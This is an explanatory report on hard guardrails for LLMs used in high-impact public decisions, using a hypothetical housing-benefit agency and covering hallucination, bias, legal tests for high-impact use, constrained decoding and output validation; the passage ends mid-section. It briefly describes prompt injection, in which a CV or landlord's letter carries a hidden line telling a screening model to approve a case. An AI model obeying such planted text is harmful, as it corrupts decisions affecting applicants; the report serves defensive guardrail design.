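# Hard guardrails against toxic, biased and hallucinated LLM output in high-impact decisions

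## What hard guardrails are and what they guard against

A guardrail for a large language model (LLM) is a check outside the model that inspects its input, output or actions while the system is in use. A hard guardrail prevents any output or action that fails the check from taking effect. Such checks matter most for high-impact decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's rights, safety, money or access to services. These decisions raise particular concern about toxic language, bias against a group, and hallucination, meaning statements that are false or that the model's sources do not support.

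Governments already use LLMs close to high-impact decisions. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Florida lawmakers put an AI system for checking food-assistance eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, and New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to streamline unemployment claims. In April 2026, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave all asylum caseworkers an LLM tool that summarises interviews.

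As a hypothetical example, an agency that decides on housing benefit runs 2,000 applications a day through an LLM. For each one, the model reads the file (tenancy agreement, payslips, bank statements, letters), summarises the evidence, recommends approval or refusal, and drafts the letter to the applicant.

### Why a prompt cannot bind the model

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the letter is complete. The model processes the agency's instructions, the applicant's payslips and the half-written letter as a single sequence. An instruction such as "never insult the applicant" makes insulting text less probable but not impossible.

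*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM, unlike a database, does not keep commands apart from data. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so text in a document can work as a command. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. A landlord's letter in a housing file could contain the same kind of line.

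In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how often instructions hold under such pressure. They wrote 2,323 scenarios in which two instructions conflict and tested 32 model configurations on each scenario five times. On average, the models followed the system's instruction 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it. They resisted conflicting instructions in content returned by a tool only 69.6% of the time, and this case is closer to that of an agency whose model reads documents written by strangers. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Even at the top score, a model would breach its instructions in about 44 of 2,000 files that each held such a conflict.

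Most files hold no conflict, but models break instructions in ordinary work too. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 business queries with rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. They counted between 660 and 1,330 violations per model, so even the best model averaged more than one per query. The total counts a wrong format the same as a serious breach, and an LLM judged the responses. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write that prompts "cannot guarantee compliance". Training has the same limit, since they describe its guarantees as statistical.

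### Hard and soft guardrails

A soft guardrail is an instruction, warning or training effect that makes a bad output less likely but cannot stop it. For example, a prompt may tell the model to be courteous, but the model can still end a refusal letter with "People who cannot keep a job should not expect others to pay their rent," and the letter goes out. A warning on the caseworker's screen is also soft, because a caseworker in a hurry can click past it.

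With a hard guardrail, the program that sends letters accepts only drafts that have passed the language check. This draft has not passed, so it is not sent. The model cannot directly access the mailing or payment system. If the check crashes or times out, the draft is also held, which engineers call failing closed.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide for programmers who use the company's coding agent, gives the same advice about its own model. It says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that must never happen, because the model will usually comply but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after a prompt injection. Anthropic recommends code that checks each action before the agent takes it and can block it, and says a real guardrail must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict.

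Some of the agency's rules can meet that standard. Software can compare the amount in the letter with the amount in the payment record and reject any mismatch. But a rule against demeaning language needs judgement. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) list the usual parts of a guardrail as banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model as judge, and monitors that can stop an action. A classifier's decision can be binding and still be wrong. The same researchers prove that, for rules about truth, no program can in general block every forbidden output while allowing every permitted one.

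Human reviewers can also act as a hard guardrail. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which specialists read every AI summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. After the national rollout, specialists no longer checked every summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that they had checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 failed.

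### Three failures that need different evidence

Toxic output is text that insults, demeans, threatens or harasses a person or group. A check can usually identify it from the text and its context. Context matters because a file may contain a landlord's racist threat, which a good summary should quote as evidence that the applicant needs to move. A filter for offensive words would flag that quotation but miss the sentence about people who cannot keep a job, which contains none. Filters do make the first mistake in practice. Ramnauth and colleagues cite work in which methods for removing toxicity also suppressed harmless language.

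A hallucination can be polite, specific and plausible, so that only a comparison with the source documents exposes it. For example, a model's summary of an applicant's file might list monthly wages from a warehouse when no document in the file mentions one. Tripathi and colleagues made this kind of comparison, counting an answer as hallucinated when it added information that the supplied material did not support. Even with that material, the models hallucinated in between 3% and 9% of answers, depending on the model. Such an error can harm an applicant in a benefits office because, as Axios notes, even a small discrepancy in reported income can remove eligible people from a programme.

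Checking each statement in a draft against the file does not reveal what the model left out. To find omissions, someone has to start from the important facts in the file and check whether the draft includes them. The Home Office's marking form shows how easily a check can let omissions through. Illingworth reports that specialists score whether a summary omits the most important facts, but a low score on that point cannot make the summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a ground for removal, so the later test was more lenient on omissions. Even so, 22% of the 203 summaries failed it, though the sample is small.

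Bias is a systematic, unjustified difference in treatment between groups defined by a protected trait, such as race or sex. For example, among applicants with the same income, rent and household size, the agency's model might recommend approval for 80% of one ethnic group and 71% of another. Each refusal letter could still be courteous and cite true facts, so someone reading a single letter would find nothing wrong unless it openly gave the applicant's origin as a reason.

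The gap in approval rates appears only across many cases, more than people tend to expect. For two groups of *n* applicants with approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone moves it, is √[(*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂))/*n*]. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 9 could be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is about 2 points, and chance is no longer a credible explanation for the same gap. In the asylum pilot, evaluators logged 334 cases with the summarising tool and 95 without it. They saw no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged that there were too few cases to test every characteristic.

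A gate on each letter will therefore miss most bias. The binding rule has to cover groups of cases, for instance by switching off the model's recommendations for a whole class once the gap passes a set limit.

### One application, from file to record

A hypothetical applicant works part-time in a bakery and has two children. Her file holds a tenancy agreement, three payslips and a bank statement. The input check confirms that the documents are readable and belong to her, and searches them for text planted to steer the model. The model then writes its summary, recommendation and letter. In the summary it adds wages from a warehouse job, which push her over the income limit, so it recommends refusal.

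The output checks run next. The letter passes the language check, but the draft fails the grounding check, which ties each statement to a source in the file, because there is no source for the warehouse wages. Software returns the draft to the model with the faulty line marked. The second draft leaves out the job, recommends approval and passes both checks.

The routing step then sends the case to human review, because the agency's rules require it whenever the recommendation changes between drafts. A caseworker with the time and authority to change the outcome opens the payslips and the bank statement, agrees with the second draft and signs it. The release step sends the letter and starts the payment only after the caseworker has signed. The record keeps both drafts, every verdict, the caseworker's decision and the time of each step. It also supplies the data for comparing approval rates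 between groups.

Designers arrange these stages in different ways. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, has a separate stage for each of four decisions: whether to admit a request, where to route it, what evidence to retrieve and whether to release the answer. It routes requests early, based on what the user wants. The agency routes after the output checks, when it also has the results of those checks.

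### What a guardrail can do when a check fails

The grounding check in the bakery worker's case led to a new draft. An agency has other options:

- Block the output. This suits a clear breach, but the applicant is still waiting for an answer, so someone has to pick the case up.
- Redact the faulty part and let the rest through. That works for an insulting last sentence. It is dangerous for an invented wage, because the recommendation may rest on it.
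- Regenerate the draft and put the new one through the same checks. The agency should cap the number of attempts, since every retry gives a bad draft another chance to slip through.
- Abstain, so that the system makes no recommendation and the case goes to a person, who starts from the file.
- Escalate the draft to a reviewer along with the reason for the flag. The reviewer sees the model's recommendation, which brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

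Guardrails for agents, LLM systems that take actions such as sending email or moving money, can respond in similar ways. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes them as monitors that "block, rewrite, or escalate" an action before it executes. Several checks may return different decisions about the same output, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for groups of agents, always applies the strictest decision. From strictest to least strict, its four options are to block the action, ask the user to confirm it, send the agent feedback, or allow it. Because this order is fixed, the system doesn't need another model to choose. Sending feedback alone doesn't hold up the action, so that option is a soft guardrail.

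### Measuring a guardrail's errors

A guardrail that blocks everything lets no bad output through, as Amer and colleagues point out, and one that passes everything never stops a good one. Judging a check therefore takes at least two numbers. Suppose that on one day 100 of the agency's 2,000 drafts contain an unsupported statement, and the grounding check performs as follows:

| | Check flags the draft | Check passes the draft | Total |
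|---|---|---|---|
| Draft has an unsupported statement | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Draft is acceptable | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad outputs that the check catches (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags (95 of 1,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad (90 of 185, or about 49%). Although the first two rates are respectable, the check raises more false alarms than true ones because acceptable drafts are far more common than bad ones. If the model improved until only 20 drafts a day were bad, the same check would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, and precision would fall to 15%.

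A guard's detection rate can mislead unless it is reported with the false positive rate, the share of acceptable requests that the guard flags. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested off-the-shelf guards on requests from the legal domain. Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, caught 89% of the unsafe requests but also flagged 92.5% of the acceptable ones. Another product, LLM Guard, flagged no acceptable requests and caught about half of the unsafe ones. Both guards are now old, but buyers of newer ones also need both rates.

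Many checks produce a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a draft fails. A lower threshold catches more bad drafts but also stops more good ones. At 49% precision, blocking every flagged draft would hold up more good drafts than bad ones, which is a reason to send flagged drafts to a caseworker instead. The ten bad drafts that passed are harder to deal with because they don't appear in any queue. The agency can estimate how many such drafts there are only if people also read a random sample of the drafts that the check let through.

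## Deciding which decisions count as high-impact

Every hard guardrail stops some good drafts along with the bad ones, and each stopped draft makes a household wait. An agency therefore has to decide which uses of its LLM are serious enough to justify the delay. It should classify each use separately, because the same model can be used for very different tasks. The housing agency's LLM might explain the office's opening hours to one person and recommend ending another person's rent support.

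### A procedure for classifying a use

Deciding whether a decision counts as high-impact involves tracing the LLM's output until something changes for a person. A summary might go to a caseworker, who signs a decision that starts or stops a payment. Sometimes ordinary software comes in between. For example, an LLM might read an applicant's payslips and enter a monthly income, and a fixed rule might then refuse anyone above the limit. Even when applied correctly, that rule would refuse the bakery worker if the model had entered invented warehouse wages as her income.

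The next step is to measure how much the output sways the outcome. A small experiment does this better than counting how often caseworkers agree with the model, since a caseworker may have reached the same view from the payslips. The agency takes 200 closed files on which the model recommends refusal and splits them at random into two groups of 100. Caseworkers who have never seen the files decide one group with the recommendation on screen and the other without it. If they refuse 62 in the first group and 41 in the second, the recommendation has raised refusals by 21 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect may be larger in everyday work, because people in a trial may read more carefully than people with a queue.

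A decision's impact also depends on how serious its effect is and whether anyone can reverse it. The worst plausible error matters more than the typical one. If an approval arrives a week late, the agency can pay the missing week. But a wrongful refusal can lead to rent arrears and eviction, and a back payment six months later does not get the tenant's flat back. Volume matters too, because an error in 1% of 2,000 daily drafts affects 20 households a day.

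The final question is who can contest the result. The applicant has to know that there was a decision, know the reasons, and have a way to challenge it before the harm is done. A refused applicant at least gets a letter, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly told not to apply has no decision to appeal, and the agency may never hear of the mistake.

A use of an LLM is high-impact if its output feeds a decision about a person, could change the result, and could do that person serious harm. Harm that is hard to undo or contest calls for stricter checks. A use that meets these criteria is high-impact even if the person can appeal, because an applicant can lose her home before anyone hears the appeal. If the agency can't yet tell whether a use meets one of the criteria, it should treat the use as high-impact until it can. A named official should sign the written reasons for the classification and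 reassess the use whenever the model, the prompt or the way staff use the output changes.

### Four uses in the housing agency

| Use | Feeds into | Sway over the outcome | Worst plausible effect | Chance to contest | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | A person's choice to apply | Indirect | An eligible person never applies | None, as there is no decision | Not high-impact, within limits |
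| Summarising files | The caseworker's decision | Slight to decisive, depending on whether the caseworker opens the file | Wrongful refusal | Appeal, though the applicant may never see the summary | High-impact by default |
| Recommending refusals | The caseworker's decision | Strong | Wrongful refusal | Appeal | High-impact |
| Issuing refusals | The applicant directly | Total | Wrongful refusal that no one notices before the letter arrives | Appeal | High-impact, with the strictest checks |

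The website assistant stays out of the high-impact class only while it gives general information, such as "Part-time workers can apply". Telling someone "You earn too much" is a judgement on that person's claim. The agency can enforce this limit with a hard guardrail that blocks any answer about an individual's eligibility and directs the person to a caseworker.

Summaries of case files are harder to classify by impact. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists had to remove 9% of the summaries, so mistakes are not rare. Caseworkers will notice invented wages if they open the payslips every time, but an agency that handles 2,000 files a day cannot assume that they all do. It could put summaries in a lower class if an experiment with deliberately faulty ones showed that caseworkers still reached the right decision.

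The simplest hard guardrail for issuing refusals is a release step that blocks any refusal letter that a caseworker hasn't signed. The LLM's output then becomes a recommendation, which still needs its own checks.

### Three legal tests

Governments define high-impact decisions differently. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memo M-25-21, sets the test for US federal agencies. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on a list of uses in its Annex III. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), a state law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), sets a third test.

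| | Vought's M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect | The system's intended purpose is on the Annex III list | The output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Public benefits | On the list of presumed high-impact uses | On the list | A covered domain |
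| Main way out of scope | Written finding that the use does not meet the definition | Narrow, preparatory or similar task, with no profiling of people | Tool that only summarises, drafts, translates or routes material for human review |
| Who must comply | Federal agencies | Providers and deployers, including public bodies | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado |
| Key date | 3 April 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

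Under M-25-21, a high-impact use must affect one of several interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits and access to public housing. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. However, AI used in a benefits process is not high-impact unless its output is a principal basis for the decision. The memo does not define "principal basis", so the classification depends heavily on how the agency interprets the term. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

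For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
- Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from the person accepting the risk.
- Monitor performance and possible harm after launch.
- Train the people who operate the system.
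- Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.
- Give affected people access to human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
- Take feedback from users and the public.

The fail-safe is the memo's closest requirement to a hard guardrail, but the phrase "when practicable" gives agencies considerable discretion. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.

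Annex III of the EU AI Act covers eight areas, from biometrics and employment to migration and the courts. Its entry on essential services includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The housing agency's recommendations plainly fit. A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is for systems that do one of four things:

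- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating a file.

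None of the four grounds for exemption applies if the system profiles people, which in EU law means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market or into use.

Under Colorado's act, a consequential decision concerns access to one of seven domains, including employment, lending, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for instance as a score or recommendation. The act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", but its definitions do not specify whether that includes a public agency. A company that runs the system for the agency is more clearly covered.

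State officials are writing rules to make the phrase "materially influence" more precise. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference presumptively counts as a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or saw data that it had screened, and the outcome is consistent with it. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list of candidates and hires from the top.

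### Where the tests disagree

Suppose the agency's LLM writes a summary that lists the applicant's rent, wages and children but makes no recommendation. A caseworker with dozens of files left reads only the summary and refuses the claim. If the agency were federal, M-25-21 would cover this summary, because the caseworker used nothing else and the summary therefore seems to be the principal basis for the refusal.

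Colorado's act would probably not cover the same summary, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. The exclusion depends on what the tool does, so it does not obviously cease to apply when a caseworker relies heavily on the summary. In the EU, the agency could argue that summarising is a preparatory task, but a regulator could answer that a summary that replaces the file poses a significant risk to the applicant's rights.

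Ending the summary with a sentence such as "income appears too high for support" can change how the tool is classified, because it is then doing more than summarising. The Colorado Department of Law proposed to count any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the presumption could apply. In the EU, the sentence makes it easier to argue that the system is profiling the applicant. An agency that relies on either exemption therefore needs a check that rejects such sentences, because a model prompted to stay neutral will sometimes write them anyway.

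M-25-21 and Colorado's rules can also disagree the other way when a model makes a recommendation. Suppose the model recommends refusal, and the caseworker reads the whole file, gives the recommendation a little weight and refuses. Under M-25-21, the recommendation may not be a principal basis for the decision. In Colorado, it would trigger the presumption, and the organisation would have to show that the caseworker's own review mattered much more than the recommendation.

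The three rules differ even on the website assistant. Vought's list includes the "ability to apply for" benefits, so an assistant that controls who reaches the application form could count as high-impact. Colorado excludes a chat tool if no one intends or configures it for consequential decisions and a usage policy bans using its content in such decisions. Annex III covers evaluating eligibility, so an assistant that gives only general information should fall outside it.

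### What is in force

Of these three sets of duties, only those in M-25-21 apply in December 2026. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

The EU's duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already fall under EU safety law. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

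Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024 and never applied it. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* recounts how lawmakers failed to amend it in 2025 and then postponed it from February to June 2026. SB 26-189 replaced it when the governor signed the bill in May 2026. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* explains that the new act drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The new act mostly requires disclosure. Organisations must give notice before using the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, a plain-language account of its role. They must also keep records, and applicants gain the right to correct data and request human review.

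The new act covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Polk treats that date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after publication to comply. The state had offered only to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, the act gives most organisations 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible.

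xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, created some uncertainty by suing over the 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. Colorado has since replaced that act, so the suit gives organisations little reason to put off preparing for January.

### The dispute over scope

Industry groups argue that a low threshold subjects harmless tools to legal duties. CCIA, which represents technology companies, objects in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that any "non-de minimis factor" can bring a tool into scope. In California, by contrast, the technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. AFSA, a trade association for lenders, goes further in *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Law Rulemaking* (2026) and would regulate only wholly automated decisions. Under that approach, the housing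 agency's recommendations would fall outside the law if a caseworker had any meaningful part in the decision.

It is hard to prove that a caseworker's part in a decision was meaningful. If 25 caseworkers share the agency's 2,000 daily recommendations, each handles 80 a day. A seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves less than six minutes per case to read a tenancy agreement, payslips, bank statements and letters. Many of those caseworkers would have the authority to disagree with the model but little time to find a reason. In July, EPIC (2026), a US privacy research centre, and two consumer groups asked the state to close loopholes in the act. At the October hearing, EPIC argued that many of the draft rules would still let organisations avoid responsibility.

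Colorado's officials considered two standards for when an output is too minor to count. The stricter one exempts an output only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." The looser one exempts any output that was not a substantial factor, which can be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that the looser standard would make it easier to argue that a tool is out of scope. The October draft adopted the looser standard, with the Chamber's support.

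Crenshaw still objects that the presumption applies whenever the human decision matches the output, so a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger it every time. He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption is only a starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that holds the evidence.

The kind of evidence matters more than the presumption. One example listed under the stricter standard in the Colorado Department of Law's notice is a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Such a record is hard to fake and easy to collect on a sample of files. The looser standard lists an independent review of substantial information, together with the authority and knowledge to decide. A caseworker who sees "refuse" and then skims the payslips might appear to meet it, even if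 the recommendation shaped what she looked for. An experiment like the one with 200 closed files would help to distinguish a review like hers from an independent one.

When the industry complains about cost, it mainly means the cost of legal duties such as notices, explanations and records. A grounding check on file summaries creates none of these duties, so the agency can make the check binding even where the law treats the summary as harmless.

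## Writing rules that software can enforce

A check can be binding only if a program can apply it. "No toxic, biased or false output" is a goal rather than a rule because it doesn't specify what counts as toxic or false, or who decides, so the agency has to break it into rules. A program can enforce some of these rules without error. For the rest, it can only estimate whether a letter complies, and the agency has to set a limit on how often the estimate may be wrong.

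One way to sort the rules is to ask whether two programmers, working independently, would write programs that give the same result for every letter. If so, the rule is exact. "The letter contains the applicant's case number" is exact, but "the letter is courteous" is not.

| Goal | A rule that software can enforce exactly | A rule that needs an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic output | The letter contains no phrase on a banned list | At most 1 in 10,000 released letters demeans the applicant |
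| No false output | Every amount equals the figure in the payment record | At most 1 in 1,000 released letters states an income that the file does not support |
| No biased output | The reason for refusal comes from a fixed list of legal grounds | Approval rates for comparable applicants of different ethnic groups differ by at most 3 percentage points |

Exact rules only partly cover the goals they serve. The banned list would not catch the sentence about people who cannot keep a job, and the payment record can repeat a landlord's mistake about the rent. The agency therefore needs both kinds of rules.

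Even a rule about amounts must be written carefully. A letter that states £140 a week agrees with a record of £606.67 a month, but a program that compares only the numbers will reject the letter, so the rule has to specify the unit and the rounding. Better still, the model can leave the amount blank, and software can fill it in from the payment record.

### Limiting what the model can write

The agency can enforce some rules while the model is still writing. Along with the letter, it asks the model for a record with four fields: a recommendation, a reason code, the weekly income and the pages of the file that support it. A schema, a machine-readable description of the record, lists the required fields and the values each may take. The recommendation must be "approve", "refuse" or "refer to a caseworker".

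Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing text outside the schema, whereas a prompt can only make such text less likely. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes how software assigns zero probability, at each step, to every token that the schema does not allow next. Suppose each recommendation is a single token and the model gives "approve" a probability of 45%, "refuse" 30% and "refer" 5%. The other 20% goes to tokens outside the schema, such as "probably". The software removes that 20% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.80, which gives 56.25%, 37.5% and 6.25%. In general, a permitted token with probability *p* ends up with *p*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens.

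*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) includes a proof that this method is sound, meaning that any output the model finishes will fit the schema. In practice there are exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, lists three:

- The model may refuse the request, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema.
- The output may hit its length limit and stop halfway through a record.
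- A value from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters, without any error message.

The last exception can change a decision. A program that expects "Refer to caseworker" may not recognise "Refer to Caseworker", and if it treats every unrecognised value as a refusal, it will refuse the case because of a capital letter. Anthropic's schemas also cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so they would allow a weekly income of minus £400.

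Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that it does no harm if the schema permits the right answer. For a given piece of reasoning, the probability of the right answer is divided at each step by *Z*, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Since *Z* is never above 1, the probability of the right answer cannot fall. In their tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which held the prompt and output format constant, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation, with gains of up to 17.4% when the constraint also ruled out invalid answers. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

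*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that small models lose accuracy when they must answer directly in a strict format. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 15.24% of a set of school mathematics problems this way, but 39.0% when it could first write a free draft and then convert it. These results support letting the model reason in ordinary text and constraining only the final record.

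Whether the schema permits the right answer matters more to the agency than the choice of format. If the only permitted recommendations were "approve" and "refuse", the software would force the model to pick a wrong answer for a file with a missing payslip. Every schema for a high-impact decision needs a value that means "a person should look at this".

### Checking the finished record

A record can fit its schema and still be false. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes constrained generation as controlling "form but not content". In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, returned a valid record 99.3% of the time but got the whole record exactly right only 46.9% of the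 time. In one record, a model described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American". The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models with reasoning switched on would probably score higher. But no schema would have caught the extra word, and no schema would catch an invented wage, because it is still a number in a field that requires a number.

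Validators, programs that run after the model has finished, catch some of these errors. The agency's validators could apply the following rules to every record:

- The record is complete and fits the schema, whatever happened during generation.
- The weekly income is not negative, and it equals the total that software calculates from the listed payslips.
- A refusal has a reason code, and that code is one that the law allows for this type of tenancy.
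- Every page that the record lists exists in this applicant's file.

If a record breaks any of these rules, software holds the draft. The income rule would have stopped the bakery worker's refusal, because no payslip showed the warehouse wages. The page rule checks only that a page exists, not that it supports the statement citing it. Judging support requires a source check, which can make mistakes. An agency that uses Claude also has to build the page field itself, because Anthropic's citation feature does not work with its schemas.

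### Why no guardrail can be perfect in general

The validators above look up numbers and compare them. Rules about what a text means are harder to enforce. Amer and colleagues worked out when such a rule can have a perfect guard, which stops all the forbidden outputs and none of the permitted ones. They treat a rule as the set of texts it forbids. The rule is decidable if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer about whether the rule forbids it. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard is possible exactly when the rule is decidable.

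Half of the proof is immediate. If a program can decide the rule, that program can serve as the guard.

For the other half, suppose that someone has built a perfect guard. The guard may check the prompt as well as the output, so testing a text requires a prompt that produces it. A program can find one by trying every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces the text. This search always ends because the model can produce any text. The program then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict shows whether the rule forbids the text. The search and the guard together therefore decide the rule, so if no program can decide the rule, no perfect guard can exist.

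A similar argument shows that a guard for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions.

A program can always determine whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can enforce a rule that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and allows every true one. No program can decide in general whether another program will ever perform a harmful action, either.

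The theorem counts possible texts, however rarely they occur, so it does not give a guard's error rate in practice. All the mistakes could fall on texts that no applicant will ever receive. For any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like, but the proof gives no general way to build it.

The theorem also does not apply to outputs of limited length. There are only finitely many possible two-page letters, so a complete table of verdicts exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. Undecidability is therefore not the main obstacle for a housing agency. Anyone can check whether a payslip shows £412.50. Checks on letters fail because language is ambiguous, classifiers make mistakes, and nobody has defined "demeaning" precisely enough to say which letters the rule forbids. The theorem is most useful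 for challenging a supplier who promises a perfect guardrail for any rule.

### Putting the gate on the action

Actions are easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists when the violation is an action on a fixed list, provided that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. It only has to compare the next action with the list. No program can always determine from another program's code whether that program will send a payment, but a monitor at the payment system can stop the payment when the program attempts it.

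This advantage disappears when the violation is in the content of what is sent. To stop every false letter, a gate has to detect which letters are false, which is the original problem. The agency should therefore write rules as conditions on actions wherever it can. For example, "Never send a refusal unless an authorised caseworker has signed this version of the letter" requires only facts that the agency's systems already hold, whereas "Never send a wrongful refusal" requires a judgement about the whole case.

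The gate for that rule must confirm that the reviewer's identifier comes from the login system, because a model can write a plausible staff number into a draft. It must also confirm that the identifier belongs to someone who currently has authority over this kind of case, and that the signature applies to the exact text. Software can check the text by computing a short digital fingerprint of the letter when the caseworker signs and again just before release. If someone changes a word in between, the fingerprints differ and the gate blocks the letter.

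Anthropic's strict tool use relies on constrained decoding to apply a schema to the inputs a model passes to a tool, such as a program that sends letters. The case number will then have the right format, but it may still belong to another applicant, so the gate has to look it up.

The gate fully enforces the rule only if every letter has to pass through it. If an old batch program can still send letters through the same mail server, the rule covers only part of the agency's post. The gate guarantees a signature, but the agency has to make sure by other means that the caseworker read the payslips before signing.

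### Writing down a tolerated error rate

For rules that software can only estimate, Amer and colleagues recommend writing the errors into the policy. It should set a limit on each kind of error, describe the use and the attackers that the limit assumes, and name the people who review the mistakes. The agency's rule on income might read:

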